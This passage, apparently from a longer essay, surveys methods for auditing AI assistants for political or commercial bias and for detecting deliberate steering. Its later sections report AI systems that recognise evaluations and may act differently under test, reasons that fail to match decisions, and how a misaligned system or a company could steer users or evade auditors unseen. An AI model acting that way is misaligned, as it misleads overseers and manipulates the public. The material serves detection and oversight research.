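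Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. GPT-5.5's Sentiment Consistency was 38.0% when it judged its own answers, 41.7% under Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.8% under Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Phan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 ranks third of six leading models under three judges but last under Gemini, although they report that the ranking of models holds across judges. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. But models trained on similar text may agree because they share a bias. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when one side got a real argument and the other got a remark about how complex the issue is, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair and Claude did not.

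### Who decides what matches

Some of the 50 pairs match affirmative action with meritocracy, empathy with logic, and the supermarket Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Somebody had to decide that these are counterparts. Many supporters of affirmative action would say they believe in meritocracy and want to make it real, so they would reject the pair before reading either answer.

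Another pair sets drug decriminalisation against the war on drugs. The war on drugs has half a century of results, while few places have tried decriminalisation for long. A model that wrote more about the failures of the war on drugs might be biased, or might have more evidence to draw on. The benchmark's list of techniques includes false balance, which means giving equal weight to unequal arguments. The judge is therefore supposed to penalise a model for treating the two sides differently, and also for treating them alike when the evidence is lopsided. To do this, the judge has to assess how lopsided the evidence is.

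Testers can avoid some of this by inventing the evidence. They could write a budget plan with made-up costs and results and ask a model to assess it twice, once labeled Democratic and once labeled Republican. The facts would be identical, so if the criticism were consistently harsher under one label, the evidence couldn't explain the difference. This tests for a double standard between parties, though it can't show how much doubt a real policy deserves.

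Symmetry is also easy to fake. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%. Part of that gain came from helping less, and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric lists the faults that count as bias, so a grader can score one answer without a partner to compare it with. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five:

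- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage, meaning that the answer stresses one legitimate perspective or omits others when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing political questions without good reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in response to angry questions, and angry liberal questions had the largest effect. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common faults.

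OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity and used them to develop the rubric and check the grader. These answers serve as neutral versions, even though the rubric seems not to need one, and OpenAI's staff decided what went into them. Even these answers did not score zero. The word "legitimate" in the definition of asymmetric coverage leaves a similar decision to whoever writes or applies the rubric. If neither the grader nor the reference answer includes the data-centre discount, an answer that leaves it out won't lose marks for the omission.

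OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most people aren't asking about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political answers. The evaluation also excludes web search, including the choice of sources, where much agenda control could take place.

### Asking users from both parties

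Users, rather than experts or AI graders, can judge whether answers are slanted. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall took this approach in the Stanford study mentioned earlier, in which supporters of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in the answers to most questions. Agreement between the two groups makes the finding harder to dismiss as partisan.

In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that users saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. OpenAI later tested its models with its own rubric and found little bias. The two tests used different questions and perhaps different model versions. They also measured different things, since a polite answer can follow most of OpenAI's rules and still strike readers as left-wing.

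One answer, from an Alibaba model, was that the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chances. It left out victims' families and the question of whether executions deter murder, and users rated it as left-leaning. They could notice these omissions because most Americans have heard those arguments. Few residents have heard of the data-centre discount, so few would notice if an answer left it out.

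An answer may look more neutral because it leaves viewpoints out. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the public's viewpoints each model's answers covered, and compared this coverage with the ratings from the Stanford study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to have ratings further from neutral (r = −0.41), but the comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

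Hall accepts that users may be wrong about what is neutral and may see accurate statements as biased. Hall also warns that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. In the budget dispute, the status quo is the data centres' discount.

### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

The first three methods examine what a model writes. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines how that writing affects its readers, and compares the effect with that of a process many people consider fair.

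In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts with competing views. The researchers then survey the same people again. People who disagree about tax may still agree that this is a reasonable way to change one's mind about it.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Conversations about the proposals tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The relationship was statistically significant both for American political issues (p = 0.02) and for rules about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no sign of it among people who had discussed travel.

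The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with AI did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this explanation.

The comparison can miss a tilt because it measures whether the shifts correlate across proposals, not whether they match in size. If a model added half a point to support for every proposal, the correlation would not change. Similar shifts can also come from different causes, and a poll's result depends on its briefing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't choose the briefing material from a "view from nowhere". If the experts left out the data-centre discount, a summary that also left it out would pass a check against a poll on the city's budget.

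Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration and some other issues because the facts had changed since the last poll. The polls on chatbots matter most for detecting a tilt in developers' favour, but they came from a forum run with Meta, which is itself a developer. A model that departs from a poll may have given people better information, so it isn't necessarily at fault. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference individually, especially those that benefit the company that made the model.

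### Checking coverage against outside figures

Some topics can be measured by a number that neither the press nor a chatbot controls. In *Partisan bias in economic news*, Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2011) counted stories about unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit in about 140 American newspapers between 1996 and 2005. They compared the counts with the official figures under President Clinton, a Democrat, and President George W. Bush, a Republican.

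Nobody knows how many stories an unemployment rate of 6% deserves. But if two newspapers face the same rate, and one runs more stories about it when a Republican is president while the other runs more when a Democrat is, the economy can't explain the difference. When unemployment was one percentage point above average, newspapers that strongly tended to endorse Republicans ran about 10% fewer stories on it per month under Bush than under Clinton, while those that strongly tended to endorse Democrats ran about 7% more.

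Coverage of the budget deficit followed readers' politics more than editors'. When the deficit was a percentage point above average, newspapers with strongly Republican readers published about 20% more articles on it under Bush than under Clinton, and those with strongly Democratic readers published about 28% more. The increase in both groups could have many causes, so only the gap between them suggests partisanship. That gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the previous period's deficit instead. They found no partisan pattern in coverage of inflation.

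Larcinese and colleagues therefore claim only to have measured newspapers' positions relative to each other, not to have shown which ones were fair. If every newspaper had ignored unemployment under both presidents, the method would have found nothing. It also works only for issues with a suitable statistic, which privacy and dignity lack. And a tester who chooses unemployment over wages has already chosen what to emphasize.

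The method would be easier to apply to AI than to newspapers. Larcinese and colleagues had to rely on actual changes in the president's party, while a tester can give a model hundreds of invented briefings in which only the unemployment rate and the governing party vary. Suppose a rise in the rate from 4% to 8% adds three sentences about unemployment to the average summary under a Republican mayor and one under a Democratic mayor. The tilt is the difference of two sentences, and the tester can measure it without deciding how many sentences would be right.

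### One budget, two summaries

Back in the city with the £10 million gap, suppose the assistant could write either of two summaries. The short one gives service cuts and property tax half a page each and omits the data-centre discount. The full one covers all three options in proportion to the responses. The auditor applies every method to both, with these invented results:

| Method | Short summary | Full summary |
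|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts: argue for cuts, argue for property tax | Passes | Passes |
| Rubric, with a grader who sees only the summary | Little bias | Little bias |
| Ratings by residents of both parties | Neutral | Leans slightly left |
| Deliberative poll, in which support for ending the discount rises from 20% to 45% | Readers' support stays at 20% | Readers' support rises to 38% |
| Share of responses that favour ending the discount (20%) | Gets 0% of the space | Gets 20% of the space |

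The paired prompts can't distinguish between the summaries because they test only how the assistant argues. The full summary would score higher on the rubric if the grader had also read the consultation responses. Residents prefer the short summary because each party finds its own proposal in it, and because some conservatives see the full summary's passage on data centres as an attack on business. The poll and the consultation responses both favour the full summary.

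These results are consistent because the short summary treats the two main camps evenly but omits a fifth of the responses. It favours neither the left nor the right, but it does help data-centre owners, so what a councillor should be told depends on which of these they ask about.

The omission might also be reasonable. If national law fixed the discount, the council couldn't end it, and the assistant would be right to leave that option out or give it one line. The auditor would have to look up the law, because none of the five methods would reveal this.

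### Finding what nobody asked about

Paired prompts cover only topics the tester has thought of. A tester who has never heard of the data-centre discount won't write a pair about it, so the assistant could pass thousands of other pairs without anyone learning that it never brings up the discount.

Open-ended questions can find such gaps. The auditor could ask the assistant how the city might close its budget shortfall, repeat the question 200 times in different words, and count how often each option comes up. The auditor again doesn't know how often a fair assistant would mention each option, so they would compare options with similar public support. Suppose three other ideas, each backed by about 200 residents, appear in 55% to 65% of answers, while the data-centre discount appears in 4%. That difference would need an explanation even though the right rate is unknown.

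The list of options has to come from somewhere other than the assistant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got theirs from the public by having 1,208 Americans write down their views on some of 60 questions, vote on each other's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. Software grouped people by their votes, and an answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control, there were six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them, together held by about two-thirds of people, would score 0.33, or 0.66 when weighted by popularity.

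On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints. Even counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the total was only 69%. This bears on how well competition protects users, because it suggests that someone who consulted all eight would still miss nearly a third of the viewpoints. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.)

Researchers can check a summary against its source documents. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. They then gave another model only the summary and had it try to reconstruct what each speaker had argued. If it couldn't reconstruct a speaker's argument, the summary had probably left that speaker out or misrepresented them.

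The paper uses a toy debate to explain why summaries need to be checked speaker by speaker. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste and Ringo wants pastries instead. A standard measure of summary quality gave 0.71 to a summary that left Ringo out and 0.62 to a fair paraphrase of all three. Checking speaker by speaker reversed the order, giving 0.51 to the summary without Ringo and 0.56 to the paraphrase.

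In the real debates, most models' summaries underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of the debate. The summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better, even after allowing for speaking order, mainly because of what they left out. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix the underrepresentation of mid-debate speakers, but summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced it. A council that always heard from data-centre opponents halfway through the evening could therefore get a summary tilted against them without anyone intending it.

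A model can give balanced answers to open-ended questions and still lean when it has to choose. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that many findings of left-wing bias may come from tests that force models to agree or disagree. A small Llama model from 2024 wrote balanced text about every political subject when completing 84 unfinished sentences. But Tam also found that training had left the model's internal representation of partisanship in place while cutting its connection to what the model wrote. Tam warns that a user who reveals a party loyalty might restore the connection. Auditors should therefore repeat their questions while posing as different kinds of user, and a finding of no tilt applies only to the kinds they tried.

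### What each method can support

An auditor's report should claim no more than its method can support:

| Method | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | "It helps one side's supporters more than the other's" | "It raises every important issue" |
| Rubric | "It breaks these published rules more often than its predecessor" | "The rules are fair" |
| Ratings by users | "People in both parties think it leans left" | "It is inaccurate" |
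| Deliberative poll | "It moves opinion differently from informed discussion" | "The difference is harmful" |
| Outside figures or documents | "It reacts more to bad news under one party", or "It left out this option" | "This much coverage would be neutral" |

Agreement among several methods is stronger evidence because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. For example, a badly chosen pair doesn't affect the unemployment rate, and an outdated poll doesn't affect what residents wrote in a consultation. If three methods each wrongly found a tilt in a fair assistant one time in ten, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only one time in a thousand.

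Different tests often share the same errors. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety all rely on AI graders, so if those graders lean the same way, three agreeing results may provide little more evidence than one. It would help to combine an AI-graded test with one based on human ratings and another based on official figures or source documents.

Passing every test is weaker evidence than failing every test. An assistant that fails them all has probably done something wrong, but one that passes them all may have left out an option that was also missing from the pairs, the rubric and the poll's briefing, and that the raters didn't think of. Auditors can estimate this risk by removing an option from some summaries and counting how many removals their tests detect.

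## What signs would steering leave?

An auditor who has measured a tilt still doesn't know whether anybody intended it. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985) shows how hard intent can be to establish. In Essex County, the clerk drew capsules from a box to decide which party got the first line on the ballot, which politicians regarded as the best position. Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat, had been clerk for 24 years, and the Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws. The odds of that by chance are about one in 50 billion.

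The judges wrote that few reasonable people would put this down to chance. But the trial court had found no evidence of fraud, Caputo had not conducted every draw himself, and the result stood. Years later, one of the Republicans who sued suggested in the New Jersey Globe that a capsule might have been frozen or dented with a fingernail, but admitted to still not knowing how Caputo could have done it.

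Even an enormous tilt can be accidental. On the account in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), an agent can intend only the results it foresees. An auditor therefore needs signs that a system, or the company behind it, was responding to who would win. Six signs could help:

| Sign | What steering predicts | What accidental skew predicts | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
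| Frames vary but the beneficiary does not | Cost comes first in one town and privacy in another, and the same side gains in both | The same emphasis everywhere, so different sides gain in different towns | Anyone who can question the system as different kinds of user |
| Omitted options share a loser | Most of the missing options would have hurt one interest | The missing options are unusual or buried in long documents, and would have hurt various interests | Councils and ministries, which have both the responses and the summaries |
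| The tilt grows when a decision is close or important | More tilt before a 5–4 vote than before a 9–0 vote | About the same tilt before both | Testers for invented votes, councils for real ones |
| The tilt changes on the date of a new version or instruction | A sudden change on one subject, perhaps shortly before a vote on it | A new version changes answers on many unrelated subjects | Outsiders can date the change, but only the developer knows what it altered |
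| Stated reasons do not predict choices | The system drops its stated rule when the rule would hurt the favoured side | Reasons often fail to match choices here too | Anyone who can vary a request and read the explanations |
| Behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use | Balanced answers in tests, tilted ones in use | Differences come from how testers word their questions, and favour no particular side | Developers and large customers |

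Steering by a developer would probably leave different signs from steering by a misaligned system. If a company added one blunt instruction before a referendum, the system's answers would change suddenly, but the tilt might be the same however close the vote was. A misaligned system might have had its aim since training, so the tilt would not begin at a later date, but the system could adapt it to each audience.

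### Who gains and who loses

To check whether an assistant's framing always benefits the same party, testers could invent several towns and ask it to summarize the same proposal for each one, to limit AI in the town's planning office. Some of the towns should already want the limit, because an assistant that flatters its users will also change its emphasis from town to town. A flattering assistant would give those towns more reasons to adopt the limit, while one steering against it would emphasize whatever might put them off.

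If the same group always benefits but the system doesn't adapt in this way, that is only weak evidence of steering. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models screen job candidates, approve loans and admit students. They changed one detail of each application, such as the applicant's name, and checked whether the decisions changed in ways the models' reasoning didn't explain. All 22 gender biases they found favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The models came from rival companies, so similar training is a simpler explanation than a shared plan.

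Detecting steering from omissions requires comparing the omitted options with all those the assistant could have omitted. Suppose that, across many consultations, a fifth of the options residents propose would cost data-centre owners money. If an assistant omits 20 options for unrelated reasons, about four of them will be options that would cost the owners money. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 times.

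The auditor would still have to rule out an ordinary explanation, such as the tendency of summaries to leave out what people say halfway through a meeting. Testers could move the omitted proposals to the start of the record. If the assistant then keeps them, their position caused the omission.

### Tilts that depend on the stakes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to test what an agent intends without access to its thoughts. Roughly, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if some other action would suit it just as well once that outcome was guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't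 intend to destroy it.

A tester could ask an assistant to summarise the same consultation responses twice, saying once that the council is split 5–4 and votes next week, and once that it has already voted and wants the summary for its archive. An assistant that leads with cost out of habit will do so in both summaries. One that is trying to influence the vote has no reason to slant the archive copy, unless it expects somebody to use that copy later. But it might also fail to notice the difference and slant both, which would make it look innocent. This is a limitation of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, which matches an agent's real reasons only if the agent adapts well when its circumstances change.

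Economists have used the same logic to detect cheating in sumo. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) analyzed more than 32,000 bouts. Wrestlers fight 15 bouts in a tournament, one a day. The eighth win raises a wrestler about 11 places in the rankings, compared with about three for any other win. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. For wrestlers still within reach of an eighth win, the excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 points on day 13. There was no clear excess on day 11.

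Wrestlers with more to gain might have tried harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort couldn't explain. The next time the same two wrestlers met, the earlier loser won unusually often, which suggests that the earlier winner was repaying a favour by losing. The extra wins in decisive bouts disappeared when the media were paying close attention to cheating, and wrestlers whom two former wrestlers had described as honest did no better than usual in those bouts.

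AI summaries could also be more slanted before close votes for an innocent reason, because close votes attract more lobbying and the assistant may have more slanted material to summarise. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing consultations, keeping the documents identical and changing only the expected vote. Real voting records are harder to interpret, but the system wrote the summaries for those votes when there was no test for it to recognise.

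### Changes of date and changes of reason

Every new version of a model changes something, so a jump in how often an assistant lists one interest's option first is more suspicious when it affects one subject and leaves others alone. Auditors have to start asking questions before the change because they usually can't test the old version afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 40%, they would need about 820 answers from before the change and 820 from after it, which is easy to do with automated questions. If the assistant searches the web, a scandal in the news could also cause a jump on the same day.

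Explanations can reveal a bias that the answers alone would hide. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same level of debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed with the applicant's religion, it cited religion only about an eighth of the time.

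This resembles steering, because the same party benefited even when the framing changed. But training could have produced this pattern without anyone intending it, and the researchers' method doesn't depend on whether a model hides its reasons deliberately. Mismatched reasons are therefore better evidence that a tilt exists than that anyone intended it.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. Like paired prompts, though, it covers only the biases chosen for testing, and here another language model generates that list.

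### Tests and ordinary use

A system can behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families studied. These figures don't show how often models make this judgement unprompted or act on it.

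OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Replaying real conversations may make it much harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified standard tests as tests almost 100% of the time, but it classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell replayed conversations from real ones.

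Developers have far more of these conversations than anyone else. OpenAI's estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when it used its own recent data, and 2.44 when it used a public collection. But a council could replay its own past requests with the winners and losers swapped, which would give the system few signs that it was being tested.

A company could deceive auditors by applying a hidden instruction only to ordinary accounts, or only in one country, even if the model couldn't recognise the auditors. Auditors should therefore also collect answers through ordinary users' accounts.

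### Four hundred decisions

Suppose an assistant lists three options for each council decision. One option always benefits the same property developer, and it comes first 40% of the time. If the order had nothing to do with who benefits, that option should come first a third of the time.

An auditor needs about 400 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this tilt at the usual 5% significance level, at which a fair assistant would be wrongly flagged one time in 20. Over 400 decisions, a fair assistant would put the developer first about 133 times, and the auditor would treat a count of 152 or more as suspicious. The tilted assistant would average 160, so its count would usually, but not always, reach 152.

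A council that makes 40 such decisions a year would need ten years to accumulate 400, and would probably have changed assistants by then. After one year, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the tilt. An auditor who pooled the records of ten similar councils could have that many decisions within a year.

The number of decisions the auditor would need depends heavily on the size of the tilt. About 65 would be enough if the developer came first half the time, but it would take about 6,300 if the developer came first 35% of the time.

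Pooling works only if the same interest gains in each council and the decisions are reasonably independent. Ten councils voting on one regional bus plan provide much less evidence than ten councils voting on separate plans. The assistant may also have a good reason for its order. If it lists the cheapest option first, and the property developer's option is the cheapest 40% of the time, that option will come first 40% of the time without any steering. Testers could give the assistant the same options with a different beneficiary and see whether the order changes.

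### Too many suspects

An auditor who doesn't know whom the assistant might favour may test for many beneficiaries, such as landlords, unions, bus companies and each political party. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the assistant favours no one. The same problem arises when someone reads the decisions first and then names the interest that seems to have done well, because they have in effect tested every interest.

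One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 is held to a 0.25% standard. Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction. Detecting the 40% tilt would then take about 760 decisions instead of 400. Another remedy is to use one set of decisions to find a suspect and a fresh set of 400 to test only that suspect. The Essex County result would still be significant after any such correction, because there were only two parties to suspect and the result was very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

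Looking for several signs in the same suspect also helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose one tilt in 50 is deliberate, and each of three signs is four times as likely under steering as under accidental tilt. If the signs are independent, finding all three raises the chance of steering from 2% to about 57%. With these invented numbers, an auditor could have good grounds to investigate but not to accuse anyone of steering.

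### The attribution problem

Even after an auditor establishes that a model's output is tilted, the tilt could have come from training, hidden instructions, the documents a search tool retrieved or a later adjustment to the output. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026), who works at the São Paulo consultancy Bluecore Consulting, gives a short proof that outputs alone can't identify the source.

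A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software then picks a word according to those probabilities. If the model gives a word probability P and the company would prefer Q, the company can multiply P by Q/P before the software picks, which turns it into Q. This works as long as the model gives a nonzero probability to every word the company wants to be possible.

Suppose a company's model is equally likely to open with "cost" or "safety", and the company multiplies the first probability by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. The system then opens with "cost" 60% of the time. A second company trains its model to produce these same adjusted probabilities directly, so it needs no adjustment afterward. Both systems give users the same answers with the same frequencies, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart even from a million answers.

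The proof shows that two such systems can match, but real ones may not. Camargo notes that response times, or the word probabilities some companies provide, might reveal the adjustment. A sudden change that affects only one subject also makes some sources of the change more likely than others. Camargo offers no evidence that any major company secretly adjusts its models' outputs for political or commercial ends.

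Finding the source wouldn't show whether the steering was intentional either. A developer can train a bias into a model on purpose, or write an instruction without foreseeing its effect. Knowing the source mainly helps an investigator decide whom to question.

### What records and access add

Outsiders can test a published prompt by removing one instruction at a time to see which one causes a tilt, as researchers did with Grok. This method can't trace a tilt that comes from training or from an unpublished instruction.

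Version records would help explain sudden changes. If a tilt appeared on 3 March, an auditor could check whether the company had altered the model, its instructions or its search tool that day. Camargo proposes signed logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and hardware that certifies which model and settings are running. These measures would show that a company was running the system it had declared, but not that the system was fair.

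With an open-weight model, an auditor can run a separate copy and compare its answers with those from the company's service. If both use the same version and settings but only the service's answers are tilted, the tilt must come from the company or its search results.

Auditors with internal access to a company could learn the most. They could switch off each layer in turn, compare the model with earlier versions, and read the messages and test results that show what employees knew. European law gives outsiders narrower access. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to give approved researchers access for studying systemic risks. That covers X and LinkedIn, but probably not a summariser inside a ministry.

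Fixing a procedure is sometimes easier than proving who abused it. The New Jersey judges recommended that the clerk face the witnesses during future draws, remove the barrier between them and show the slips from both capsules. They also urged the parties to settle such details beforehand, because courts can seldom provide a remedy after an election. A council could likewise shuffle the options itself and have someone compare each summary with the original responses. These steps would reduce the effect of any bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

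### Steering that leaves no usable sign

Steering a single decision leaves no pattern to find. Even Plott couldn't be sure that the flying club's agenda had worked. An assistant that slanted one summary before a close vote would be at least as hard to catch. Users seldom notice a slant, so they might not complain.

Rare triggers are almost as difficult to detect. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. An instruction that applied only to questions about one county's ballot measure could easily affect a smaller share of messages than that, and auditors would find it only if they asked about that measure. A company could also introduce a tilt in small steps over a year, so that no sudden change would show when it began.

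The hardest case to detect is a company that discovers an accidental tilt in its own favour and leaves it alone. The tilt would look accidental on every sign in the table, because it began as an accident. Only the company's internal records could show that somebody had noticed it and decided not to fix it.
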